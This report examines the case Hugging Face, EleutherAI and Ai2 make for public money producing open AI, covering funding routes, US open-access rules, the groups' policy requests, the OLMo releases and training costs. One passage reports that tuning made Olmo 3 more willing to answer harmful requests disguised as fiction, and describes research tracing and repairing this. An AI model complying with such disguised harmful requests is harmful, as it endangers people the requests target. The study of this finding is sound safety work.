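# Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2 on why public money should produce open AI

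## What do the three groups mean by open AI, and how does public money reach it?

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2 publish AI models, or the data and software for making them, for anyone to use. Hugging Face is a company that hosts other people's models and datasets. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that grew out of an online chat server, and Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. All three have urged governments, mostly the US government, to pay for AI that outsiders can use and inspect. They argue that openness makes research reproducible, lets outsiders scrutinise AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. People use "open" for anything from a single downloadable file to the complete record of how a model was made, so how many of these benefits public money could bring depends on what developers release.

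### The parts of a model

Developers build a language model from text such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer programs. They collect the text, filter it and mix it in chosen proportions to make the training data. The training code feeds this data to the model in small pieces called tokens, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right prediction slightly more likely. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released in 2022, has about 20 billion weights, which take up roughly 40 gigabytes at two bytes each.

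Training takes weeks or months, so developers save copies of the weights along the way. These copies are called checkpoints, and researchers can compare them to see roughly when a model picked up a fact or a bias.

Pretraining, the first long pass over the text, produces a model that can continue a passage but answers questions unreliably. For the Olmo 3 family, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists two further stages, "midtraining" and training on long documents, followed by separate branches of tuning. In tuning, a model imitates sample answers, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and is trained on tasks that reward success. Each stage has its own data and produces its own weights. Ai2 also estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work and the rest into the final model. This is an internal figure from a group with a stake in it, but if it is even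 roughly right, releasing only the final weights leaves out most of the work that the compute was used for.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through a website or programming interface. Outsiders can study the model's answers on the developer's terms, until the developer changes or retires that version. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series. Users can run it on their own machines and retune it, but they often cannot find out what data it was trained on. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) adds checkpoints and evaluations to that list, on the grounds that researchers need them to reproduce results and test claims about safety.

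Hugging Face defined openness a little differently. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on models with widely available weights. Hugging Face replied in March that openness should cover at least three components: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms of training and deployment. Unusually, it included deployment, arguing that a model's effects depend partly on the system around it and that weights are of little use to people without the computers or skill to run them. It also accepted gating, where an independent organisation grants access for specific research projects, as a way to reach many kinds of user without releasing everything to everyone. Hugging Face could therefore count a model as widely available even if it was released less fully than Ai2's models.

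EleutherAI's own history, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), has a third emphasis, on doing the research itself in public, using a server where strangers could watch unfinished projects and join them. It distinguishes this from releasing the finished products. No grant rule discussed below covers this kind of openness, and it is hard to see how one could.

### Who the groups are and what they stand to gain

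EleutherAI began in July 2020 because OpenAI had not released GPT-3, then the most capable language model. Its first members, mostly software engineers and hobbyists, set out to build a public replica. Phang and colleagues reported that by 2022 the group had released models of 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion weights, an 800-gigabyte dataset named the Pile, and a testing toolkit that many other laboratories adopted. Cloud companies and individual donors supplied the money and computers. Phang and colleagues also acknowledged that volunteers lost interest and delivered work late or never. EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023, with Hugging Face among its donors. In June 2025 it announced the Common Pile, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text.

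Ai2 has had much steadier funding. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, created it in 2014. It is a 501(c)(3), the standard form of US tax-exempt charity (AI2, 2023). It employs about 200 people, and its major funding comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, another Allen entity. Its best-known products are the OLMo language models, which it releases with their data and code.

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive since July 2023, stepped down in 2026, and GeekWire reported that he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, said that the cost of "extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to weigh whether philanthropy should try to keep pace. Microsoft then hired Farhadi and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Peter Clark, a founding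 member of the institute, became interim chief executive and still held the post in August, when Ai2 (2026) announced a larger hosting agreement with Hugging Face.

In *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*, Bishop (2026) reports that Google gave the institute about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits in November to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. Ai2's flagship public project, which is to produce open scientific models, has a much larger award of $152 million. Slightly less than half of that is public money, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia (Ai2, 2025).

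Hugging Face is the only one of the three with shareholders. It has offices in the United States and France, and it sells hosting, computing and business subscriptions built around the Hub, its free public repository. Investors including Google, Amazon and Nvidia invested $235 million in 2023. The company later declined a further $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor could sway it, according to a Financial Times report cited in the newsletter *Can Open Source Keep AI Honest?*

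Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the policy question. If funders require researchers to deposit models and datasets publicly, the Hub is the obvious place, and some of the people who come for the free service will end up paying for something. The August agreement gives an idea of the scale. Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, and users had downloaded Ai2's releases from the Hub more than 50 million times since spring 2024.

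The two non-profits have a more direct stake, because they compete for the grants and computer time that they want governments to expand. An institute whose own board doubts that charity can pay for the largest models has good reason to look to public funders. The three groups are also tied to each other as host, donor and recipient, so their public agreement shouldn't count as three independent judgements. These interests don't refute their arguments, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the groups' own statements.

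### The routes public money takes

The most familiar route is a grant, in which an agency pays for salaries and equipment and can attach duties to the money. Ai2's NSF award is a cooperative agreement, which works like a grant except that the agency stays involved in running the project. Part of the award paid for a new cluster of Nvidia machines that Ai2 began using in May 2026. A commercial cloud company manages the cluster.

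Governments can also give away time on supercomputers they own. Recipients get processing power but no cash, so they need other funding for salaries. US Energy Department facilities generally charge nothing to outside researchers who intend to publish and full cost for proprietary work, so free access already carries a mild condition of openness. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers compute, data and tools, works partly in the same way.

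National laboratories can build models with their own staff. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reported in August that the Energy Department had started to produce open-weight models for science. Finally, the government can buy AI through procurement, but these deals rarely involve openness. In August 2025, for example, the US General Services Administration arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise, which runs on a closed model that researchers can't examine internally, at $1 per agency for a year.

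The clearest early case of the supercomputer route is BLOOM, a model trained by BigScience, a research collaboration of more than a thousand people that Hugging Face started in 2021. Two French public bodies, the research agency CNRS and the supercomputing agency GENCI, gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience trained BLOOM there from March to July 2022 on 384 Nvidia A100 processors, using about 1.08 million processor-hours. The model has 176 billion weights and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could then download the weights from the Hub.

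A French public grant of computing time produced BLOOM, a model on the scale of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. BLOOM doesn't fit neatly into the categories above, because its licence forbids certain uses and researchers had to apply for access to parts of the training corpus. The collaboration also worked in an invitation-only chat space, which Phang and colleagues contrasted with their own public one. Each of the three groups would answer differently if asked whether the grant had produced open AI.

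That autumn, EleutherAI, Mila (a research institute in Montreal) and LAION (a German non-profit that makes datasets) won time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The award came through INCITE, the Energy Department's competition for time on its largest machines. One product was RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with 3 and 7 billion weights that the partners trained with the company Together and released in 2023. Training ran on 3,072 of Summit's V100 processors, about a ninth of the machine.

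That is eight times as many processors as BLOOM had, for much smaller models, partly because of the hardware. Summit dated from 2018, its designers had physics simulations in mind as much as AI, and its chips did not support the number format that most developers of large models now prefer. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman recalled working with Oak Ridge's staff to teach them about language models and bring the training of such models to the laboratory's machines. She described the award as the only major one of its kind and EleutherAI as "very much the exception rather than the rule".

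### What US rules already require

Researchers who take federal money already owe the public access to their work. In August 2022 the acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) sent all federal agencies a memorandum, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022). It recommended that agencies make publicly funded papers, and the data behind them, free to read as soon as a journal publishes the papers, and it set the end of 2025 as the deadline. Under the previous guidance, from 2013, papers could stay behind a paywall for up to a year, and only agencies that spent more than $100 million a year on research had to comply.

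The memorandum is still in force, though its future is a little uncertain. By May 2026, according to the open-access coalition SPARC's list, twenty agencies had updated policies in effect and nine, including the Defense Department, did not. GAO's *Federal Research* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that NSF's plan did not fully address how others may reuse the papers it funds. In January, Congress attached a non-binding request to a spending bill, asking OSTP to report on the "process of repealing" the memorandum. *OSTP to review potential “repeal” of Nelson Memo*, from the publishers' association STM, reported that the association had heard the administration was reviewing its options. The memorandum had not been repealed by October, when Marcum's *Open Access Week Keynote* (2026) described most major funders as having begun to carry out the policy.

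Whether the policy covers model weights depends on whether they count as scientific data, which Nelson defined as recorded factual material "of sufficient quality to validate and replicate research findings". If a university team publishes a paper on a model that passes a medical exam, another laboratory can hardly check the claim without the weights or months of retraining, so there is a decent argument that the weights qualify. But "factual material" sounds like observations and measurements, and a trained model is closer to a product. Neither weights nor software appear in the definition, and it excludes "preliminary analyses", which a reluctant team could use as an excuse to withhold its checkpoints. A grant recipient who kept the weights private would probably be within the rules.

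Other federal texts come closer to requiring the release of weights. The Department of Energy counts "codes, software and algorithms" and "numeric information" as digital data, and weights are numeric. NASA's science directorate requires the scientists it funds to share software as well as data. Guidance from OSTP (2025), issued under a 2025 executive order on "gold standard science", calls for the sharing of all components of research, including "analytical tools". An agency could use these phrases to justify demanding weights, but none of them plainly requires their release. NSF's updated rules took effect in December 2025 and January 2026 for new awards only, so on their face they don't apply to the 2025 award to Ai2.

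The general grant regulations also give the government a right to obtain and publish data that a recipient produces under an award. They define research data, in the text reprinted in Authors Alliance's *Legal Pathways to Open Access* (2024), as the recorded factual material "necessary to validate research findings". If weights count as data in this sense, an agency could ask for them and publish them itself, though it is not required to.

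The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 seems to work against openness. Before it, federal agencies usually kept the rights to inventions they had paid for. The Act lets universities, other non-profits and small companies own such inventions and license them, even exclusively. In return, they must report each invention to the agency and give the government a free licence to use it. The Act remains law, and Nelson's memorandum explicitly leaves patent and copyright intact.

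Yet Bayh-Dole covers only patentable inventions and protectable plant varieties. A new training method might qualify, but a file of 20 billion weights almost certainly does not. Whether copyright protects such a file is unsettled, since US copyright law requires a human author. So the Act neither requires a recipient to release weights nor prevents an agency from making their release a condition of funding. But a university that hopes to patent a training method has a reason to delay the code and documentation that a fully open release would include, because most countries refuse a patent once the inventor has disclosed the method, and the United States gives the inventor a year after disclosure to apply.

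## What have they asked governments to do?

The three groups have made three separate requests of the US government. The first is not to regulate open models, or at least not to impose rules on them that closed models don't face. The second is to spend public money on what open developers need, such as computing time and datasets. The third is to require anyone who takes a grant to publish what it pays for. The government could agree to any one of these without the others; for example, it could fund an open laboratory and still let every other grant recipient keep its models private. From 2023 to 2025, the groups mostly asked for money and for freedom from new rules. In March 2026, Hugging Face asked for release to be a condition of funding.

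### Money and freedom from restrictions, 2023 to 2025

In her 2023 statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, asked for the Energy Department to sponsor more AI research and for money for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). She said no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion or more parameters, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She attributed the difference to governments that gave their universities computers.

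Of her requests, she stressed clarity on copyright most. She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but felt legally unsafe. Publishing a training set shows copyright holders exactly what the developer copied, so a developer who keeps it private is harder to sue. An agency that required funding recipients to publish their training data would therefore increase their risk of being sued, unless Congress or the courts had settled the law first.

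Biderman's main example of the harm done by secrecy was Minerva, a mathematics model that Google built in 2022 and that outside mathematicians could not use. EleutherAI responded by reproducing it and releasing the result. More public computing time would help with such work. Requiring openness from grant recipients would not have opened Minerva, because Google is not a grant recipient.

Restrictions on open models were a real possibility by then. President Biden had ordered a report on open-weight models in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gathered its comments for that report. Hugging Face asked for rules that target particular uses and apply to open and closed models alike, not a blanket exemption for open models. It also wanted "robust transparency requirements" for all commercial products. It opposed using a single threshold, such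 as the amount of compute used in training, to decide which models are dangerous. It asked for money to test models and for infrastructure for public-interest researchers, but did not ask that the recipients release anything.

EleutherAI took a firmer position. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, it warned that restricting open-weight models would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. Much richer organisations agreed. The data company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models. It would therefore be hard to credit Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2 in particular for whatever NTIA decided.

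NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. It advised the government to monitor the risks, measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and keep the option of restrictions. For the time being, the groups had most of what they wanted on restrictions. NTIA also acknowledged that proof of danger might come only after a model's release, and developers cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

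The next large consultation came in February 2025, when the Trump administration's White House science office, OSTP, asked what should go into a national AI Action Plan. NITRD's archive *Comments Received* holds 10,068 responses. In its response, Hugging Face (2025) asked the government to expand NAIRR, offer tax incentives for contributions to public data repositories, and set aside part of its publicly funded computing for open-source projects. It argued that data had become a separate barrier, because publishers were licensing text to proprietary developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, which small open developers could not afford.

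The computing set-aside is close to a condition of funding, since closed projects could not use the reserved share. But it would bind only the teams that applied for that share, and others using the same public machine could keep their models closed.

Ai2 (2025) recommended to OSTP that the government avoid burdensome rules on open-source AI and invest in a "truly open ecosystem" by funding several types of institution and encouraging them to share models, data and code. In its summary of the response, Ai2 did not propose requiring them to share. This is slightly surprising, because an institute that already publishes its data and code would lose little from such a requirement and might gain an edge over other applicants.

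In May 2025 Hugging Face's *Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* asked the federal government for a permanent NAIRR, the digitisation of public records and cultural archives, and openly available models in biology, medicine, chemistry and physics. It argued that private investors neglect work with high public value and low profit, and that the government had filled such gaps before with GPS and the internet. Hugging Face did not propose a rule on release for all of an agency's grants. An agency that commissions an open model settles the question of release for that project without needing such a rule.

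Hugging Face answered two more consultations on federal science policy that winter, from OSTP in December and the Energy Department in January. Its idea of a general rule may therefore slightly predate March 2026. Its index of its policy work lists 18 responses to the US executive branch between June 2022 and March 2026. Judging by their titles, its EU and UK submissions were mainly about regulation, including the EU's AI Act and copyright.

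### The proposal to make release a condition of funding

In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department then asked for advice on how to train 100,000 scientists and engineers, a fairly narrow part of the mission. Hugging Face (2026) replied that training grants would achieve little unless the department also changed what its projects have to produce.

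Its core recommendation was to make open, reusable artifacts "the default output of every DOE-supported program". To get funding, projects would have to deposit these artifacts, with standard documentation, in a department-backed repository. The department would also judge grant applications partly on the quality of the artifacts and how much other groups reuse them. Projects could delay release or set conditions on it for security or intellectual-property reasons.

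Hugging Face called grant scoring the most direct lever the department has, and predicted that without it release would become a box-ticking exercise. That seems right, because a team that must publish but gets no credit for it can upload a poorly labelled file and move on. But scoring is difficult because reuse comes years after the award. Reviewers can only look at what an applicant released in the past, which favours established laboratories and crowded fields. A dataset on a rare alloy might be invaluable to the twenty people who need it and still score badly. Hugging Face also proposed that students produce a dataset, benchmark result or documented model as part of their degree, which would at least give newcomers something to show.

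Its evidence for the grant condition is mixed. Among the more than 850,000 models it analysed, the share disclosing their training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It attributed the fall to incentives and said federal programmes were in a good position to reverse it. But it gave no separate figure for federally funded models, and a grant condition wouldn't apply to companies and hobbyists who take no grants, so the decline could continue even if every recipient complied.

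Hugging Face also pointed to CASP, a contest run since 1994 in which researchers predict the shapes of proteins and organisers score the predictions blind. Hugging Face credits the contest with enabling AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model. This is a good argument for funding benchmarks over decades, but a weaker one for compulsory release, since entrants can compete without publishing their models. The Materials Project, a public database of materials, is a more relevant example. Hugging Face says it serves more than 600,000 users from a single federal investment.

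The proposal is least clear about models. Hugging Face's core recommendation lists "datasets, models, benchmarks, documentation". Its later list of what every project should deliver consists of curated datasets, documented code, reproducible pipelines and benchmark suites, but no models. Hugging Face also asks for model cards, the standard documents that describe a model, and wants the department to host scientific models, so it probably expects projects to deliver models too.

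A grant agreement would have to specify whether the model's weights must be published. Suppose a university team uses Energy Department money to adapt a language model to fusion research. Under the core recommendation, the team would publish the adapted weights. Under the list of deliverables, it could keep the weights and publish its data, code and test results. Other researchers could then rebuild the model in principle, if they had the processors and could obtain the same starting model.

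Hugging Face doesn't say who would grant exceptions either. It calls them "tiered" and "risk-based" without describing the tiers or setting a limit on delay. If the recipient decides, almost any university hoping to license its work could claim an intellectual-property reason, and the default would have little effect. If the department decides, it needs enough staff who can judge the risks of a protein model or a reactor dataset to avoid holding up publication. In its 2024 comment, Hugging Face favoured having independent organisations control access to sensitive material, but it doesn't repeat that idea here.

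Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in how the department builds the repository. It advised the department to treat the work as "infrastructure procurement rather than a research project", which means buying a service, and named its own Hub as one of two working examples. The department could reduce this conflict of interest by allowing deposits with any host that meets a published standard.

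### The claim of a 2,000-fold return

Hugging Face has supported its requests for public money with estimates of the economic return. In 2024 it told NTIA that money spent on open technology "pays off over 1000x" elsewhere in the economy. A year later it cited an estimated "2000x multiplier effect" to OSTP, saying that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion for the companies using them. The numbers behind both claims come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 study by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou.

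The economists estimated that paying programmers to write all widely used open-source software from scratch one more time would cost about $4 billion. If every firm that uses the software had to write its own copy, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,200 times as much.

This ratio is effectively a count of users. If a program costs *c* to write and *n* firms use it, one rewrite costs *c* and separate rewrites by every firm cost *n* × *c*, so the ratio is *n* regardless of how much the program benefits them. Over many programs, the ratio is the average number of firms using each program, weighted by the program's cost. A ratio of 2,200 is good evidence that firms reuse open software very widely, but it isn't a rate of return.

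A free program saves each firm the full cost of writing it only if the firm would otherwise have written it itself. Most would buy a substitute, share the work or do without. Say 1,000 firms use a program that cost $1 million to write. Rewriting it separately would cost them $1 billion, or 1,000 times the original cost. But if a vendor would have sold each firm a substitute for $20,000, the free program saves them $20 million in total, or 20 times its cost.

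Widely used software has, by definition, already succeeded, but a funder has to pay for projects before anyone knows which ones will catch on. If one project in a hundred reached 2,200 firms and the other 99 cost the same and reached nobody, the whole programme would average 22 firms per project.

AI models fit the calculation even less well. An ordinary program costs almost nothing to run, but anyone who runs a large model has to pay for the processors. Models also become outdated quickly. Hugging Face told OSTP that models with 2 billion weights could now do what had required more than 100 billion two years earlier. If so, the cost of replacing an older model has fallen sharply, and so has any value based on that cost. Companies also already give away capable open-weight models, so a publicly funded one is worth only what it adds to them. Applied to Ai2's $152 million project, the multiplier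 would predict an implausible $304 billion in value.

Hugging Face also cited an estimate that open source contributed between €65 billion and €95 billion to European GDP in 2018. This claim is more modest, but the company didn't say how much spending produced that contribution, so readers can't calculate a return from it either.

Requiring grant recipients to release their datasets and models is easier to justify economically than spending more public money on new open models. Once a grant has paid for a dataset or model, the only added costs of releasing it are documentation, checking and hosting. If a few other laboratories use it instead of repeating the work, the savings could easily cover those costs. With more spending on new open models, the benefits have to cover the whole cost of building them.

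### What Washington did next

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. *The White House's plan for open models*, an Interconnects commentary by Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Ai2, calls this a shift in federal policy. Biden's executive order had said little about open models beyond a testing requirement for very large ones. NTIA's report was much friendlier to open models but had limited power to set the agenda.

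In the plan, the White House backed NAIRR and wider access to computing for academics and start-ups, much as the groups had asked. It also moved towards attaching data conditions to research funding. It recommended requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their research, and having reviewers of new proposals consider the impact of an applicant's earlier datasets. Hugging Face's idea of scoring grants on reuse therefore had a precedent in White House policy eight months before its March response. But the recommendations do not cover model weights, and they bind researchers only once an agency writes them into its own terms.

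Genesis has since become a large programme. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects in the programme's first-year cohort in October. It is less certain how much of the money is new. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has had to dispute reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang.

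Some of what the Department of Energy is building resembles Hugging Face's proposal. The department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* describes the American Science Cloud, a platform to host and distribute AI models and scientific data. The platform could serve as the repository Hugging Face proposed, though its existence does not oblige anyone to deposit models there. The department has also turned to open-weight developers for its own research. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, which builds open-weight models, would supply the national laboratories.

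The department's most direct step is Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research that it announced in July with Arcee, an American AI company. Arcee secured the compute and handles the training, according to its *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). In August the department opened the wider programme, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, to outside contributors. The deadlines are 14 August for contributions to pretraining and 25 August for fine-tuning, with further rounds about every three months (Bennet, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

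The Department of Energy plans to release Genesis-Science-1's weights, a technical report, and public workbench and demonstration materials, but it does not list training data or training code. Unless the department adds them, Genesis-Science-1 will be an open-weight model, less open than the models Ai2 already publishes. Gil describes the model as "trained on the real work of the national laboratories", some of which is presumably too sensitive to publish.

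The Energy Department has chosen to release Genesis-Science-1, a model it is helping to build, but Hugging Face had asked for release to be the default for every project the department supports. As of early December 2026, there is no clear evidence that the department or any other funder has made releasing models a general condition of its grants. Existing public access rules still cover papers and the data behind them. Individual awards can include extra requirements that are not announced in press releases, so some of the 297 Genesis projects may have to publish their models anyway.

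## What can outsiders check when data, code and checkpoints are released?

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Ai2 all argue that researchers can't do reliable work on a model they reach only through its developer's online service. Without weights, data and methods, they are, in Ai2's phrase, "left studying a black box". Suppose a team measures how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose, and a second team repeats the test six months later and gets a different rate. If the company has changed the model in the meantime, neither team can tell whether the first result was wrong. In its 2024 comment to NTIA, Hugging Face said that forced version changes make research less reliable, as do hidden processing of inputs and outputs and limits on seeing the probabilities behind a model's choice of words.

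To test whether a model has memorised a novel, researchers can give it one page and check the probability it assigns to the exact words of the next. A service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide those probabilities, so researchers have to use a much cruder test.

Test questions that leak into the training data cause a related problem, because a model can then score well by recalling the answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how this misleads people who experiment on open-weight models whose training data is secret. If a model has already seen the benchmark, reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers does. The experimenter may then credit a new method for gains that come from memorized answers.

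Biderman told the Senate forum that papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and that only publishing the evaluation code, data and settings can fix this. She also said that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models, and that commercial safety filters do more to make a model look safe than to make it safe. She gave no figures, but a company that sells a model has a reason to play down its flaws.

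Downloadable weights let researchers keep testing the same version of a model, since the file on their disk doesn't change. To check properly for memorised text or leaked test questions, they also need the training data. Ai2's models are the best examples of how useful that data is.

### The OLMo releases

Ai2 released its first OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, in February 2024, along with Dolma, a training dataset of 3 trillion tokens. *Dolma* (2024) compares the smaller OLMo with TinyLlama, the only similar model trained on roughly as much text. The smaller OLMo did better on four of eight tasks.

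Ai2 then released OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights in November 2024 and one with 32 billion in March 2025. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the release included the full training data, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints, and the models often matched or beat open-weight rivals such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with less computation. In Ai2's own later tests, however, the untuned 32-billion model scored 20.5 on a suite of programming benchmarks, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored 48.3.

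Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Its main dataset, Dolma 3 Mix, has 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. The larger model trained on 5.5 trillion of these tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and another 100 billion that included long documents. Ai2 also published the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text it drew the mix from, and a 150-billion-token sample for people with less compute. In December it released Olmo 3.1, after training the 32-billion model with reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

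Ettinger and colleagues tested tuned versions of these models against open-weight ones of about the same size:

| Benchmark | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.2 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (a harder mathematics contest) | 0.9 | 13.4 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 10.6 | 49.9 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
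| MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 77.1 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 44.6 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

By the end of 2025, Ai2's model scored higher than Qwen 3 on both of these mathematics tests, though it was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. It was still ten points behind on graduate-level science. Ai2 made these measurements itself. All four models are now far behind the best open-weight ones.

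The 2026 releases are smaller. In March, Ai2 published Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-weight model with a more efficient design. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November, announced five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 trained them on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens before two shorter training stages, and released 1,707 checkpoints with them. The largest averages 56.5 on Ai2's benchmark suite, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly larger model trained on more than twice as many tokens.

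According to VentureBeat, Olmo 3 and the earlier releases carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. But Ai2 can license only what it owns, and the writers and publishers whose pages are in Dolma keep their copyright.

### What researchers have done with each part

With the training data, researchers can look for the source of a model's answer. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 launched in 2025, finds long runs of words in an answer that appear verbatim in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. A user who gets a false date from the model might find a web page with the same mistake. But a match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. The same phrase may occur in many other documents, and a model can also learn a fact from documents that word it differently. Ai2 advertised "full traceability back to training data" when it launched Olmo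 3, which is more than word matching can provide.

Outsiders need both the weights and the training data to get closer to the causes of a model's behavior. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) estimated how strongly each document in a sample of Olmo 3's training data influenced the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions on four benchmarks. The estimates for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl grouped them into 576 bins by topic and format, with 24 of each. Reasoning about social situations and reasoning about science depended on clearly different parts of the data. As a check, Riedl made the model unlearn influential topics. Forgetting literature, for example, hurt the social-reasoning score more than random forgetting within the topic did. Riedl calls this partial validation, which is fair, since unlearning a topic from a finished model isn't the same as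 never having trained on it.

Outsiders can use checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appears during training. EleutherAI built its Pythia models for this purpose in 2023. The 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, have 154 checkpoints each, and were all trained on their data in the same order. EleutherAI's researchers compared how often terms occur in the training data with how well the models answered questions about them. In models with 2.8 billion weights or more, a clear link appeared only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. With only the final weights, the researchers could have found the link but not when it formed.

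Pythia is outdated. As Ai2 points out, its largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Olmicro is meant to replace it.

Researchers can also go back to a checkpoint, change one thing and train again. The Pythia team replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones for the last stretch of training, and the retrained models showed less gender bias on the test the team was targeting. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, did something similar with Olmo 3's preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used in tuning. According to Ai2, tuning had made the model more capable overall but also more willing to answer harmful requests, for instance when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this new willingness to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one refused, then tested changes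 to the data meant to restore the refusals without losing the other gains.

Goodfire's method also found a cluster of prompts for fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Tuning had made Olmo more willing to write such stories. An auditor working from a list of known risks would have missed this change. It is trivial, but other unexpected changes might be serious.

It is harder to say how far such findings apply to the much larger closed models that most people use. Ai2 fitted a trend line to its four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the fifth and largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging for experiments on small models, but all five share the same design and training recipe. A closed model with different data and tuning could have quite different flaws, and work on Olmo can only suggest where to look for them.

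### What it costs to repeat a training run

All of these studies inspect a training run or redo part of it. Repeating the whole run costs far more, but it is a much stronger check because it tests whether the published recipe produces the published model.

A standard estimate of the computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the weights. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training code works out the correction. For the main stage of Olmo 3 32B, that gives

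6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations.

An Nvidia H100 processor can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Ai2 used, and Ettinger and colleagues got about 41% of that, or roughly 405 trillion. At that speed, the job takes about 720,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), which cost about $1.4 million at their price of $2 an hour.

The real run took longer than estimated by the formula, which leaves out some of the model's computation and assumes that nothing crashes. Ai2 used 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35 days, or about 980,000 GPU-hours and nearly $2 million. Ettinger and colleagues put the total at 56 days and $2.75 million, including the later stages, tuning and tests. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 adds about $0.2 million at the same price per GPU-hour.

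A large company, a national laboratory or a project with a public grant on the scale of BLOOM's could afford this, but an ordinary university group could not. Even with 64 H100s, more than many departments have, the full job would take about two and a half years. Anyone repeating it could skip most of the exploratory work that Ai2 paid for, since Ai2 has published the resulting recipe.

Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full repetition. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, they retrained the smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, on Google's chips with Google's software. They completed the main training stage of about 5.93 trillion tokens and the shorter stage after it, and matched Ai2's results on data held back from training. The main stage alone would cost about $430,000 on H100s at Ai2's speed and price.

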